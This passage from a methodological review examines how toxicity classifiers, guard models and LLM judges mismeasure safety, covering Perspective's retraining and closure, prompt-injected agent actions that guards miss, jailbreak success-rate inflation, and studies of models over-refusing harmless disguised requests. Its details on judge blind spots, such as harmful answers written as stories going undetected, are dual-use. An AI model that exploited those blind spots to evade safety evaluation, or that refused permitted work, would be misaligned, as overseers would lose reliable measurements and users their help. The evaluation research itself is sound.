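*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested PolicyGuard on ATBench. PolicyGuard's F1 was 87.6 on its own benchmark and 7.1 on ATBench, although both consist of agent records. AgentDoG scored 71.1 on ATBench and 60.6 on PolicyGuard's benchmark, where flagging everything would score about 60. ATBench formats its records differently, and its task is to judge whether the agent did anything unsafe, without being given a specific rule. The comparison can't show which of these differences matters more, but it does show that agent records vary too much to be treated as a single kind of input.

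AgentDoG's score of 71.1 is also far below the 93.0 its developers reported. GPT-5.2's score fell from 90.7 to 66.5 between the same two studies, so the most likely explanation is that ATBench became harder.

Pham and colleagues also tried to change the form while keeping the subject fixed. They rewrote 1,000 cases from ordinary chat-safety datasets as longer conversations, agent records and records of several agents working together. After training on these, the smallest Qwen3Guard's F1 on ATBench rose from 9.8 to 66.4, while its scores on ordinary prompts and answers barely changed. The gain suggests that form had been the obstacle, but the guard may simply have gone from flagging almost nothing to flagging a great deal. If about half the records are unsafe, as in the original ATBench, flagging everything would score about 67, and the study reports neither accuracy nor a false positive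 rate for this test.

The share of unsafe inputs a guard catches can also vary widely with the kind of harm, even when the form of the input stays the same. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested guards on single tool calls from several sources. Qwen3Guard caught 85% of the unsafe calls from AgentHarm, where users ask for harmful things, but only 1.7% of those from AgentDojo, where the user's request is harmless and a prompt injection misleads the agent. Llama Guard 3 caught 81% and 22%, respectively. A call that sends a file to the wrong person may contain no harmful content, as with the jailbreaks that Llama Guard passed as safe.

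The evidence doesn't support a general rule that form matters more than subject. A guard seems to transfer well to new subjects when the record's layout and the question the guard must answer both stay the same. A company that adds a map site to its shopping agent might need only a small check of PolicyGuard. If it switches to an agent that logs its actions differently, or starts using the guard to block actions instead of auditing finished records, it should treat the old results as evidence about a different task.

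## Toxicity scores used as research data and training filters

Jigsaw built Perspective to help people moderate comments. Researchers and AI developers later used its scores to measure the tone of political debate, choose training data for language models and grade the text those models write. In these uses, no moderator checks whether a high score is right.

### How a moderation tool became a research instrument

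Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, of which 18 are critiques. They sorted the other 223 by type of use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a baseline to compare other classifiers with | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure online discourse | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |

Perspective is one of the things being tested in the first group, while the other 140 papers use it as a measuring tool, so its errors become part of their findings. The counts are approximate because one person sorted the papers, and a language model used as a check produced the same label for type of use only 80% of the time. The filtering category also looks rather broad, since it includes the ToxicChat paper, which presents a test set rather than a training corpus.

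Perspective appeared in 2017, when governments were pressing platforms to remove abuse and research on detecting it was just beginning. It was free, took about a tenth of a second per text and worked in many languages. Google's backing and Jigsaw's work with Wikimedia and the New York Times also gave it credibility. Its popularity later became another reason to use it. RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, a widely used suite of tests for language models, both relied on Perspective, so anyone who wanted to compare a new model with published results needed Perspective scores too.

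In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used the tool to help evaluate their models' output and remove harmful training data.

### Reading toxicity as incivility

In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (2022), Frimer, Aujla and colleagues ran a classifier on all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009 and reported a 23% rise in incivility over a decade. The Los Angeles Times, in *The mean tweets are coming from inside the House* (2022), also called this a rise in incivility, but explained that the score reflected how likely someone was to find a tweet rude or disrespectful. Hartmann and colleagues list the study among those that use a toxicity score to measure political incivility without acknowledging that toxicity and incivility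 are different constructs.

Perspective's best F1 of 0.33 on congressional tweets comes from a 2025 article by Gervais, Dye and Chin, which Hartmann and colleagues cite. How bad that score is depends on what share of the tweets were uncivil. If 20% were, flagging every tweet would also score 0.33. If 5% were, flagging every tweet would score about 0.10, so Perspective would be detecting some incivility, though not well enough to identify individual uncivil tweets.

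A poor classifier can still detect a real trend if its error rates stay the same from year to year. Suppose 5% of tweets are uncivil, and a classifier catches 60% of those and flags 10% of the civil ones, so it flags 12.5% of all tweets. Ten years later, politicians are just as civil but write more about race and sexuality, and the false positive rate has risen to 13%. The classifier now flags 15.4% of tweets, an increase of 23% with no change in incivility. This hypothetical example shows why a study of trends needs human labels from both the early and the late years, though it doesn't show that the reported rise is false.

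*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Perspective could compare the civility of three television programmes: *PBS NewsHour*, MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* and Fox News's *Hannity*. Student assistants marked uncivil passages in 51 transcripts from February 2019. Two others then rated each of 219 excerpts of about 200 words on scales such as polite to rude. They judged Fox the least civil and PBS the most civil. Perspective also rated Fox the least civil, but it rated PBS less civil than MSNBC. Its scores correlated with the human judgements at 0.51 for excerpts and 0.29 for whole transcripts.

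Sarcasm was one cause of the disagreement between the raters and Perspective. The raters gave one sarcastic MSNBC excerpt 7.5 out of 10 for incivility, while Perspective gave it 0.12 out of 1. Words such as "Black", "gay" and "Muslim", which news programmes use often, also raised Perspective's scores. Length may have contributed too, because Perspective processed less than half of a typical excerpt if its 501-character limit already applied.

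Averaging scores over a programme is also a different task from moderation. A moderator needs the worst comments to rank near the top, so it matters little whether a harmless comment scores 0.05 or 0.15. Those small differences strongly affect an average, because most of the text is harmless. Hede and colleagues found that Perspective's scores were almost useless for distinguishing between excerpts that people rated below 6. They studied only three programmes in one month and deliberately included many uncivil passages. Ordinary broadcasts contain fewer such passages, so noise among the low scores would probably matter even more.

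Some researchers report the scores as toxicity rather than as a measure of something else. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used Perspective on posts from the 2024 US presidential election to test whether partisans are toxic among themselves or mainly towards the other side. This is closer to what Perspective was built to detect, but the comparison still requires similar error rates for posts to allies and posts to opponents. If people name more social groups when they argue with opponents, the scores could exaggerate the difference. Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness, because Nogara and colleagues found inflated scores for German text.

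### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain Perspective, but users could not choose a version or see which one had produced a score. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how this affected published results.

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators chose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scoring range and split each one into a prompt, which a language model has to continue, and the original ending. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same sentences in February 2023, the top quarter of the range contained about 5,200 and the bottom quarter 48,600. The number of prompts that counted as toxic, with a score above 0.5, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a 49% reduction, and Hartmann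 and colleagues repeat that figure, but the two counts give 46%.

Many of the changes were corrections. The question "Are you developing an IoT product" had scored 0.78 and now scored 0.02. The newer version also detected swear words inside longer made-up words, which the old one had missed. The new scores were probably more accurate, but they were not comparable with the old ones.

HELM had this problem because it kept the score each model received when it joined the benchmark. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of 37 models. The share of outputs classed as toxic changed for 13 of them, which caused 24 changes of rank. Most of the largest moves were only a few places, and the least toxic models hardly moved. But OpenAI's text-curie-001 climbed from 35th to 23rd when its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%,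 so the ranking had been separating models that were nearly tied.

Old scores can also distort a new study if researchers reuse the prompts' published labels. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and harmless prompts, but by 2023, Perspective rated about 10,000 of the prompts in the "toxic" group as harmless. Models tend to continue harmless prompts harmlessly, so leaving these prompts in the toxic group made the models look safer.

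Papers that copied older results were also vulnerable. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% in its original paper, which compared it with scores copied from a 2021 study. This metric is the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. When the same UDDIA texts were rescored with Perspective a few months later, the result was 23.6%. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the older methods, and UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had in its own paper.

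Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore every model or mark the old results as out of date. This check takes little effort and would work for any classifier that its owner can change remotely.

### Filtering what language models learn

A developer can use a toxicity score to remove documents before training a language model. The training data then lacks the documents that the classifier wrongly rejected, and nobody using the finished model can tell what is missing.

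Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested this at DeepMind. They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a large collection of web pages, using Perspective to remove more pages each time. The fourth and fifth columns show loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

| Pages removed | Pages kept | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | Loss on the least toxic pages | Loss on the most toxic pages |
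|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Scores above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Scores above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Scores above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The third column counts a prompt if Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5. By this measure, filtering reduced toxic output, and the two milder filters barely worsened text prediction on ordinary pages. But the model trained with the strictest filter predicted text overall only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

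The filter is partly meant to raise loss on toxic pages, since a model trained on little abuse should be bad at predicting it. But Perspective's scores determined which pages counted as toxic, so Welbl and colleagues also measured loss on Wikipedia sentences and tweets grouped by subject or dialect. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, but filtering raised loss more on the sentences about actresses. Loss also rose more on text about ethnic minorities than on text about European Americans, and more on tweets in African American English than on white-aligned tweets. African American English made up only 0.07% of the original pages, so the model had little of it to learn from even before filtering.

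Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) had reported similar harm a few months earlier in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Crowdworkers also found that the treated models wrote worse continuations for prompts in African American English.

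Xu and colleagues adjusted GPT-2 after its original training, using comments that people had labelled for a Jigsaw competition. Hartmann and colleagues cite this study as evidence that filtering with Perspective removes minority speech from training data, but Xu and colleagues didn't filter GPT-2's original training data. The DeepMind experiment is more direct evidence. Both studies used small models by today's standards, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

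In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models to compare ways of choosing data. Removing documents with high Perspective scores reduced toxic output but also made the models worse at generalizing to other tasks. One reason may be that the scores don't separate good text from bad. Books scored among the most toxic sources but were also among the most useful for training. Longpre and colleagues state that by "toxic" they mean only that a document triggered the classifier.

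Retraining a classifier also changes which documents a filter removes. Scores had fallen so far by 2023 that a team removing every document above 0.2 would probably have kept a different collection than in 2020, so a published threshold isn't enough to reconstruct the training data.

### One tool for training and grading

Using Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting model also hides its mistakes, because it makes the same ones in both steps. Suppose it wrongly flags many harmless sentences about gay people. A developer removes those sentences from the training data, and the resulting model writes fewer sentences about gay people. Perspective then flags less of the model's output, so the toxicity score improves even if the model is no less abusive.

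Developers had an incentive to filter training data with Perspective. Welbl and colleagues explain in a footnote that they chose it over another classifier because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation. They also warn that Perspective is intended for scoring comments in forums and discussions, not a language model's output.

They then had people rate a sample of the outputs. The models that Perspective rated as less toxic generally seemed less toxic to people too. But after the strongest interventions, people considered most outputs scoring above 0.75 harmless. Of the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the most heavily filtered model, 30% contained the word "gay".

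As a model produces toxic text less often, false alarms make up a larger share of its toxicity score. A developer who keeps trying to lower the score may end up mostly teaching the model to avoid certain words.

Human ratings also changed the comparison between dialects. After the strictest filtering, Perspective flagged a toxic continuation for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of white-aligned prompts. Human raters found similarly low toxicity in both groups, but with only 100 samples in each, they could have missed a modest difference. The raters used an adapted version of Jigsaw's annotation instructions, so their judgements don't test whether Jigsaw's definition of toxicity was good.

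Hartmann and colleagues describe a wider loop in which Perspective was used to label datasets, filter training corpora and grade the resulting models. Each step clearly happened, but their counts don't show how often the same project used Perspective for more than one step. They acknowledge that their evidence for a self-reinforcing loop is qualitative. Grading with Perspective continues. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method for reducing toxicity on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scores every result with Perspective, while listing Perspective's possible bias against African American English as a limitation.

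### The case for Perspective

For many of these projects, the practical alternative was worse. The original version of the web collection that DeepMind filtered had excluded any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. Longpre and colleagues cite several studies in which Perspective was far more accurate than such rules. Perspective also did better than most open hate speech detectors on the random tweets that Tonneau and colleagues collected, although it still performed poorly.

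Jigsaw was more open about Perspective than its competitors were about their tools. It published model cards, guidance on thresholds and its own research on bias against identity terms. Jigsaw's *Research* page describes a public competition based on about two million comments, which gave outsiders data to build and test other classifiers. This openness let researchers find and document many of Perspective's faults. Hartmann and colleagues accept that the amount of criticism doesn't show Perspective was worse than tools that nobody can inspect.

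Using a shared classifier also has value, because if each of the 50 papers on online discourse had used a different one, readers would have had trouble telling real disagreements from differences between tools. Retraining the classifier weakened this advantage over time, but researchers who scored all their texts in the same week could still compare them.

In their review, a position paper, Hartmann and colleagues use other people's tests to argue that researchers should own and govern their measuring tools, and they propose ten requirements for a successor. They don't estimate how many of the 223 papers reached a wrong conclusion. Some probably didn't, especially those that checked a sample of their own texts against human labels.

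### Closure and the archive

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it isn't offering direct help moving to another service. After that date, nobody can use Perspective to rescore old texts alongside new ones, which was the main remedy for unannounced retraining.

To preserve what they could, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026 and released scores for 5.9 million texts. The datasets include RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers can compare its 2020 scores with those from 2026. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets. Some of the social media posts may have disappeared.

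Because the archive can't score new texts, a political scientist who has tracked toxicity with Perspective since 2018 will need another classifier for 2027, and a jump in scores that year could reflect only the change of tool. Scoring some of the archived texts with the new classifier would show how its scores relate to Perspective's. That relationship might not hold for posts about new subjects, so the researcher would still need people to label posts from before and after the switch.

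## Harm and refusal classifiers used to score model safety tests

Perspective was an early tool for grading what language models write. Most safety tests now measure whether a model will help with a harmful request, and a judge decides whether each answer counts as help. The published score includes any mistakes the judge makes.

### From verdicts to a success rate

In a typical test, researchers send a model a set of harmful requests, often reworded or disguised to get past its safety training. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge finds that the model complied. The refusal rate is the share of answers that a refusal detector labels as refusals. The two rates needn't add up to 100%, because an answer can be neither a refusal nor any real help.

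Studies also count successes differently, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Some collect one answer per request, while others collect many and count a success if the judge flags any of them. In one published comparison, one attack method got one attempt per request and another got 392. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt, it has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of giving at least one in 392 attempts. Likewise, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, with independent errors, would report success on 98% of requests over 392 attempts each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

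Some of the requests in safety tests aren't harmful. One test set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined included a question asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A model that answers harmless requests like these looks less safe, no matter how accurate the judge is.

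### How judge errors change a ranking

Let α be the true share of harmful answers, r the judge's recall and f its false positive rate. With one answer per request, the expected result is

measured success rate = rα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both. The recall and false positive rates below follow from their other figures:

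| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Judge's recall | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B appears much less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often labelled a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that a GPT-based judge agreed especially poorly with people on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. Two newer judges gave success rates about 30% apart for the same two models.

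Changing the judge can change a score substantially. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges scored the same 12 million answers and produced success rates of 4.4% and 0.3%. The judge's instructions matter as well as its underlying model. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), evaluation methods that used the same language model differed widely in their agreement with human labels. Methods that divided the judgement into structured steps did best.

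Rankings seem more reliable than scores, at least when the models differ widely. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared a keyword judge with a language-model judge across 79 models. The two gave different success rates but similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Models with similar scores could still swap places, and two judges can agree on a wrong order. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the average success rate was 47.7% under a judge's labels and 30.1% under human labels. But the pattern being studied also appeared in the human labels, so the judge hadn't created it.

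### When a model refuses everything

A high refusal rate on harmful requests can mean that a model recognises harm, or that it refuses anything in an unusual format. To tell these apart, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, all with the text disguised in the same way:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference in points |
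|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 63% | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 30% | 61 |

A test with only the harmful requests would rank Llama first, although Llama didn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones at all when they were disguised. In plain text, it refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether refusing all disguised text is bad behaviour, since few legitimate users write that way. The result also depends on the disguise. With a different one, Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones.

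A yes-or-no judge of attack success flagged 61% to 70% of the answers to plain harmless requests, where no attack could have succeeded. It was apparently detecting that the model had answered, whether or not the answer was harmful. Zhang and colleagues therefore reported only refusal rates.

### Three ways to detect a refusal

The oldest method of detecting refusals is phrase matching, which looks for wording such as "I cannot" or "I'm unable". It takes little computation and is repeatable, but it can miss refusals worded in less familiar ways. A second method trains a classifier on answers that people have labelled. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model fine-tuned in this way to identify refusals by 32 models. The paper estimated that the classifier's errors changed its final measure of harm by at most 1.5 percentage points. That measure also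 depended on later checks of the answers, so the estimate isn't a direct test of how well the classifier recognises refusals.

Some guard models include a refusal label. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested WildGuard's refusal label on answers to XSTest, a set of prompts that measures how often models refuse safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. WildGuard agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of answers, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. The three annotators agreed with one another on 89.7% to 95.3% of answers, so there was little room to improve on WildGuard.

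A safety classifier without a refusal label is a poor substitute for a refusal detector. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to detect needless refusals and found that it usually reported fewer than phrase matching did for fine-tuned models. Llama Guard classifies text as safe or unsafe, and a polite refusal of a harmless question is safe. For a base model, which hadn't learned the standard refusal phrases, phrase matching reported fewer refusals than Llama Guard (0.4% against 3.2%). The study had no human labels for this comparison, so it doesn't establish how many refusals either method missed.

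The third method is to give a general language model written instructions for recognising a refusal. This is more flexible, but someone has to decide what counts as a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts evasive answers with no substance, as well as answers that stay on the harmful topic but leave out the specifics. If a harmless request is too vague and the model only asks for clarification, the answer is labelled "ambiguous". Another team could reasonably decide any of these cases differently and get a different refusal rate from the same answers.

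### Partial answers and unfamiliar refusals

All three methods have trouble with answers that contain both a refusal and some help. Most of the disputed cases in the WildGuard comparison were of this kind. WildGuard labelled them as refusals, while the annotators were divided.

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) combined keywords with a language model to sort answers into refusals, partial refusals and compliance. Overall accuracy was about 92%, but 86% of the answers were refusals. Agreement was 97% for refusals and only 49% for partial refusals. Partial refusals may matter most in a study of needless caution, and the overall accuracy here was almost no guide to how well the method identified them.

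The errors can also be numerous enough to change a study's main figure. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) used a small language model and phrase matching to identify refusals. Three people reviewed 500 of the answers labelled as refusals and found, by majority vote, that 136 contained a substantive answer. Many of the models had apparently qualified the requested rating so heavily that the classifier failed to detect it. If the sample is typical, more than a quarter of the recorded refusals were mislabelled.

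Chatbots built for a particular service may decline requests in their own way, such as by directing users to a branch office. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 framework for testing such chatbots (not the benchmark review of the same title by Bean and colleagues), warns that ready-made refusal classifiers may not recognise these replies.

When an agent is tested, the company that hosts its model may block a request before the model can answer. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) counts these blocks separately, has a judge read the agent's whole record for refusals by the model itself, and adds the two counts together. The total describes the service a customer gets rather than the model's own behaviour.

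In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a single detection by the refusal detector during the task ends the agent's attempt. The detector combines signals from the host's content filter with a search for phrases that apologize, express inability or cite policy in messages without a tool call. It could therefore mistakenly end the attempt of an agent that pauses to say it was unable to open a file.

### Refusals and harm in other languages

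A list of English refusal phrases can't detect refusals in Hausa, and a multilingual classifier may not do much better. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested one on ten African languages missing from its training data, where it had an F1 below 70 out of 100. The paper's own classifier scored above 90. Factors other than language probably contributed to the gap. The older classifier could process only short texts, and the new one was trained on answers produced in the same way as the test answers, with one language model writing all the refusals from similar instructions.

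Safety scores can also mislead when a model writes a language badly. Azime and colleagues found many answers to harmful requests that were too garbled or incomplete to help anyone. A detector can misclassify these as refusals, which raises the safety score. The model might become more dangerous as its Yoruba improved, even if it were no more likely to comply. A third label for unusable answers avoids this. When *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) gave judges such a label, GPT-4o applied it to 94 answers in Swahili and none in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 applied it to 71 of the Swahili answers, so the category isn't clear-cut.

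Model judges can do well outside English. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers of five Indian languages each checked 320 refusal labels assigned by a Gemma model. Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four languages and 0.56 in Telugu. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, so the low figure may reflect those prompts more than the language. The speakers saw the judge's label before marking it right or wrong, which may have made them more likely to agree.

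Judging harm across languages appears to be harder. Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere tested two open models in ten languages and had people check the verdicts of a language model used as a judge. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge and the people disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Disagreement also exceeded 5% in French, Farsi and Korean, but not in Swahili, which has less text available than Japanese or French. The amount of text available in a language is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a judge will handle it.

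The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The judge often treated the warning as sufficient. Models also avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where such refusals can seem impolite.

Both models' safety scores in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of their English scores. A judge error rate of nearly 19% could create or hide a gap of that size if most of the errors were in the same direction. The institutes avoided this problem by using the human labels for their published rates. However, most languages had few annotators, and some of them changed their minds on a second reading.

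### The same answer in another style

A judge's verdict can change even when the language and the content stay the same. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports and stories. People labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed almost perfectly. The stories caused the most trouble for the judges:

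| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, as stories | Harmless answers flagged, original | Harmless answers flagged, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the judges would therefore give a better safety score to a model that tends to answer in narrative form. The sample is small enough that each harmful answer counts for two percentage points, so WildGuard's 10-point increase amounts to five answers. (The paper's text gives the increase as 12 points, but its results show a rise from 2% to 12%.) The HarmBench classifier's increase of 24 points, or 12 answers, is harder to attribute to chance. Bullet points, by contrast, slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

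### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges do only slightly better than guessing. The team sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, both directly and with four kinds of attack. People rated the answers from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted answers rated 3 or higher as harmful. It then tested four judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

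The HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's answers, depending on the attack, so changing its threshold would not have made it reliable.

These figures don't support such a broad headline. Before anyone labelled the answers, the team ran a fifth, similar judge, StrongREJECT, and kept only the answers it flagged as harmful. This is range restriction again, because it removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Suppose a test produces 800 obvious refusals and 200 flagged answers. A judge that correctly classifies all the refusals and half of the flagged answers is 90% accurate overall but 50% accurate on the flagged answers. On the balanced sample that Eiras and colleagues used, the HarmBench classifier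 was right 83% of the time.

Some of the errors may also come from the definition of harm. The labellers marked an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. A judge designed to detect usable help would disagree with the labellers about such answers but still be correct by its own standard.

The paper also gives the total number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first is probably right, because it equals the team's 2,370 labels plus the contractors' 4,272. More seriously, the paper describes 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are reversed. Nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms if the counts are correct, but only about one in five if the percentages are. The paper also reports that answers became less common at each higher level of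 harm, which suggests the counts are correct.

The study is more convincing about attacks that search for answers a judge will flag, since they produce this kind of sample. One such attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks based on the judge's verdicts, but the lowest after the team corrected for false alarms.

### Asking several judges

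If one judge is unreliable, a panel might help. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judges, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful. Suppose each judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the four-of-five rule reduces the false positive rate from 10% to about 0.05%, and recall from 80% to 74%. If they all make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one judge.

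The coin-flip study found evidence that its judges make the same mistakes. Three of them were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the other judges got wrong. On some requests, the judges nearly all agreed with each other but disagreed with the human labels. Some of those labels may be wrong, since a check of 90 labels found 95% agreement. Wrong labels would be concentrated among the answers where every judge disagreed with the human.

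Language models used as judges don't always apply the same definition of safety. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), by Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, compared six models' judgments of answers in English and five other languages. Some answers concerned violence and other obvious harms, and the rest concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was between 0.89 and 0.93 in every language when the models judged whether a request involving obvious harm had been refused. It was between −0.04 and −0.01 when they judged whether answers about automated decisions and regulated fields were safe.

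The judges still gave matching safety labels to 74% to 79% of the answers in the second group. Most judges labeled nearly every answer safe, which produces many matches by default. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, and a majority vote would have overruled it. Without human labels, the study can't establish which view was better. The French and Farsi figures for the second group are also suspect because they are identical on all six criteria, probably through a copying error.

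Consistency within a single judge can be just as misleading. GPT-4o Mini wrote the answers in the second group and, as a judge, gave them all the same safety label in all six languages. Its labels therefore provided no information about which answers were safer.

### Correcting the score with human labels

Researchers can correct the judge's score using human labels for some of the answers. The coin-flip study multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but ignores harmful answers that the judge missed, so it can only lower the rate. Suppose a test has 1,000 answers, 300 of them harmful, and the judge flags 240 of those and 160 harmless ones, for a measured success rate of 40%. The judge's precision is 60%, so the corrected rate is 24%, below the true rate of 30%.

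A fuller correction rearranges the earlier formula:

true success rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here r is 80% and f is 160 of 700, or 22.9%, which gives 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both error rates from answers that people and the judge have each labelled. Its confidence interval allows for uncertainty in those estimates and in the test itself. The labelled answers have to include some that the judge didn't flag, because r can't be estimated without them.

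This correction is unreliable when the judge performs close to chance. The judge's recall and false positive rate are then almost equal, so the denominator is near zero and a small error in either estimate can change the result enormously.

A classifier's error rates also have to be measured on the model and the kind of attack under test. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting them separately for each, which can take a lot of labelling. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, people labelled more than 1,100 answers, but the judge's precision for each training recipe was estimated from so few of them that the confidence intervals covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

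Another approach is to drop the requests whose answers are hard to judge. In the coin-flip study, keeping only the 41 easiest of 100 requests raised average judge accuracy to 70%. The paper gives both 57% and 53% as the starting accuracy. The resulting test is easier to score, but it covers only the harms that current judges can already detect. Sending the answers on which judges disagree to human reviewers keeps the difficult cases in the test. The reviewers would also need to read a random sample of the answers on which judges agree, to catch any mistakes the judges share.

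## How to check a classifier before reusing it

Suppose a football forum wants to reuse a toxicity classifier that its developer validated on news comments. The forum gets 100,000 posts a month, too many for its volunteers to read. A local validation would go roughly like this:

1. Write down the new use and the property the classifier has to detect.
2. Compare both with the setting that the developer documented.
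3. Write a labelling guide that follows the forum's own rules.
4. Draw a sample of posts, including posts with low scores.
5. Have people who know the forum label them.
6. Estimate the error rates, overall and for each important group of users.
7. Choose a threshold.
8. Decide whether to use the classifier, change it or reject it.
9. Keep checking after launch.

The team should also decide at the start which error rates would make it drop the classifier, because after weeks of work it is easy to find reasons to accept any result.

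### Defining the use and the labels

The forum might write: "If a post abuses a person, or a group because of a trait such as race, hold it until a volunteer has read it." This specifies an action, so the team can judge which errors it can tolerate. It also rules out other uses, such as automatically banning people whose posts get several high scores.

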